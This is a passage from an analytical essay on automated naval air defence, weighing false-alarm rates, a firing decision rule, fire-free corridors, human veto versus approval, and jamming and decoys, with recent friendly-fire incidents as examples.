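or about one in six. Most of the computer's alarms are wrong because it watches so many friendly tracks. With only 100 friendly tracks, 66 per cent of alarms would be correct. With 4,000, roughly the number of friendly flights per enemy missile that Patriot crews faced in Iraq, fewer than 5 per cent would be.

Engineers can make the computer stricter about what it flags as a missile. If it flagged 90 per cent of missiles and only 0.05 per cent of friendly tracks, 64 per cent of its alarms would be correct, even with 1,000 friendly tracks. But it would also classify one missile in ten as friendly, and the ship would not fire at those missiles.

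A second check with the same accuracy would help far more. If both checks had to raise the alarm, about 98 per cent of alarms would be correct, and the ship would miss only one missile in 50. These figures again assume that the checks' errors are independent. Near Karbala, several Patriot batteries reported the same missile, but it was probably a false target that their radars had jointly produced.

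### When to fire

The two calculations can be combined in one rule: fire when the expected loss from holding fire is greater than the expected loss from firing. In symbols, the crew should fire if

q × M × (H − F) > (1 − q) × A × k

In this rule, q is the chance that the track is a missile, and M is the loss if a missile hits the ship. H is the chance that the missile gets through if the crew waits for the next opportunity to fire, and F is the chance that it gets through if they fire now. A is the loss if they shoot down a friendly aircraft, and k is the chance that a shot at one hits it. Templin describes a model of Israel's Iron Dome that similarly weighs the cost of interceptors against the damage from rockets that get through. The rule here uses the harm done by a wrong shot in place of the price of an interceptor.

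The table shows how likely it must be that a track is a missile before the crew should fire, in an example that counts only deaths. The example assumes that a missile hit kills 37 people, as on the Stark, that shooting down a friendly jet kills two, and that shooting down an airliner kills 290. It also assumes that each shot has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, against aircraft as well as missiles, and that the crew will know for certain what the track is by its next chance to fire.

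| Chances left, including this one | If it might be a jet with 2 aboard | If it might be an airliner with 290 aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 99% |
| 2 | 15% | 96% |
| 1 | 5% | 89% |

An alarm that is 17 per cent likely to be correct would justify firing at a possible jet when two chances to fire are left, but not when there are three. It would never justify firing at a possible airliner. With 4,000 friendly tracks, the crew should hold fire even at the last chance, though by a narrow margin.

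Waiting becomes much more dangerous as the missile gets closer. A ship could therefore require a person's approval for its early shots and let the system fire the last one without approval.

The rule is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. If commanders believe that a missile with a chemical warhead could kill 4,000 soldiers, the 5 per cent in the bottom row falls to 0.05 per cent, and almost any alarm justifies firing. Patriot's commanders feared a chemical attack in 2003, but none came. The rule also counts the deaths of a sailor and an airline passenger equally, whereas the law of war gives civilians special protection. A navy can use the rule to compare settings, but not to excuse a shot at an airliner.

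### Speed as an identifying mark

A Mach 2 sea-skimmer's speed leaves little time to decide but makes it easier to identify, because even the fastest fighters can't fly that fast in the thick air near the sea. If the computer flags only fast, low, inbound objects, it might wrongly flag one friendly track in 20,000 instead of one in 200. About 95 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, even with 1,000 friendly tracks, which is enough to justify firing at the last chance in either column of the table.

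This works only if the radar is measuring a real object, and the track near Karbala was false. Friendly interceptor missiles are also fast, but they seldom fly low towards a friendly ship, and hitting one by mistake kills nobody directly.

Slower missiles have no such distinguishing mark, which is partly why the Gettysburg's crew could mistake a jet coming in to land for one. The F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026 may be another example. Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026) cites an official who told The New York Times that the jet was trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile when another F-16 may have locked on to the jet by mistake. A fighter chasing a cruise missile flies much the same course at a similar speed, so course and speed would not distinguish the two.

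The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March were also flying among slower targets. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and described an attack by aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, and Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* adds that Kuwaiti F/A-18s were defending against drones at the time. It is still unclear who fired, as Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026) again attributed the losses to air defences in December.

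At Mach 0.9, though, a crew has 67 seconds instead of 26 to check the tracks that speed can't identify.

### Ways to ease the trade-off

Airborne radar gives earlier warning because it can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. From 7,500 metres up, a radar has a line of sight to a sea-skimming missile about 365 kilometres away. Even if the missile's echo is too weak to detect beyond 100 kilometres, a ship below the aircraft gets almost two and a half minutes of warning at Mach 2. To use all of that time for extra shots, the ship must be able to guide interceptors with the aircraft's data. The National Research Council called one such combination, intended for defence over land, "expensive (and possibly vulnerable)". An aircraft also has to be in the air whenever an attack might come, and any errors in the tracks it shares spread to every ship that relies on them.

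**Fire-free corridors**, routes where automatic weapons may not fire, reduce the number of friendly tracks that can cause a false alarm. If they removed 900 of the 1,000, the share of correct alarms would rise from 17 to 66 per cent. However, an enemy missile may fly down a corridor, and a damaged aircraft may not be able to keep to one. Pilots also have to learn the procedures. Whitcomb (2025), in *Press trivializes downing of U.S. Navy fighter jet with 'friendly fire' label*, recalls training as an Air Force pilot to use radio calls, code words and electronic identification when crossing friendly defences. Whitcomb believes proper procedures should have prevented the loss of the Tornado in 2003, but the British inquiry found that its crew had followed the published speeds and heights. A corridor therefore helps only if the people on the ground know about it and their computers are set up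 to account for it.

Narrower automatic rules avoid most friendly aircraft but let more missiles through. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) lists the missile attacks on ships from 1967 to 1992. Apart from a few Standard and Sea Sparrow missiles, all the weapons on the list fly slower than sound. A rule limited to targets at Mach 2 or faster would have ignored almost all of them. A ship using such a rule needs a crew that can deal with slower missiles in time, which the Stark did not have.

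**A veto instead of approval** saves time because the system doesn't have to wait for an answer. In the shoot-look-shoot example, a three-second pause for a veto still leaves time for all three shots. The first interceptor then flies for almost 15 seconds. If the crew can destroy it in flight, they have about 17 seconds to stop the first shot, more than the captains in the Red Sea said they needed. Destroying a shot in flight works only for the outer defence, because the crew can't stop a gun's shells after firing. It also uses up an interceptor, and a pilot who sees one coming may eject or fire back. The main drawback of a veto is that a wrong shot goes ahead if the operator is distracted or unsure.

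### Jamming and decoys

A ship can also jam a missile's radar or draw the missile away with decoys such as chaff. Neither will bring down an airliner mistaken for a missile, so A in the firing rule is close to zero and even a weak alarm justifies using them. Jamming and decoys are therefore the easiest defences to automate.

Decoys and jamming also have a good combat record. Schulte found that missiles hit defenceless targets 91 per cent of the time, ships that could have defended themselves but didn't 68 per cent of the time, and ships that defended themselves 26 per cent of the time. According to Schulte, decoys and jamming defeated every salvo when an alert crew used them. By contrast, the only confirmed case of a ship shooting down a missile was HMS Gloucester's in 1991.

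But one of those successes led to the loss of another ship. During the Falklands War in 1982, HMS Ambuscade used chaff to draw off two Exocets, which flew on through the chaff and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters. Twelve people died and the ship sank. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) also points out that a decoy that works against one missile may cause another, which was following a different decoy, to hit the ship they are protecting.

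Decoys may also be less effective against modern missiles than the record suggests. Much of that record comes from the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, when Israeli boats evaded every Soviet-made Styx missile fired at them, at least 47 in all. Of 20 missiles fired from 1982 onwards at ships that defended themselves in some way, 9 hit, though that is a small sample. The National Research Council warned in 2001 that newer missiles could resist many forms of jamming. According to Templin, crews also find it harder to tell whether a decoy has worked than whether an interceptor has, so they may waste interceptors on a missile that is no longer a danger.

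*Navies must focus on auto EW systems to survive hypersonic missiles* (Chuter, 2017) quotes Paul Bradbeer of the British company MASS, who wants machines to start electronic warfare countermeasures because people will be too slow. Bradbeer sells electronic warfare support, but his argument is sound because a false alarm does little harm.

Automatic decoys can also give people more freedom to hold fire. If decoys stop half of all missiles, independently of the interceptors, a crew with two chances left should fire at a possible jet only when the alarm is at least 27 per cent likely to be correct, rather than 15 per cent. A crew with the 17 per cent alarm could therefore hold fire and take a second look.
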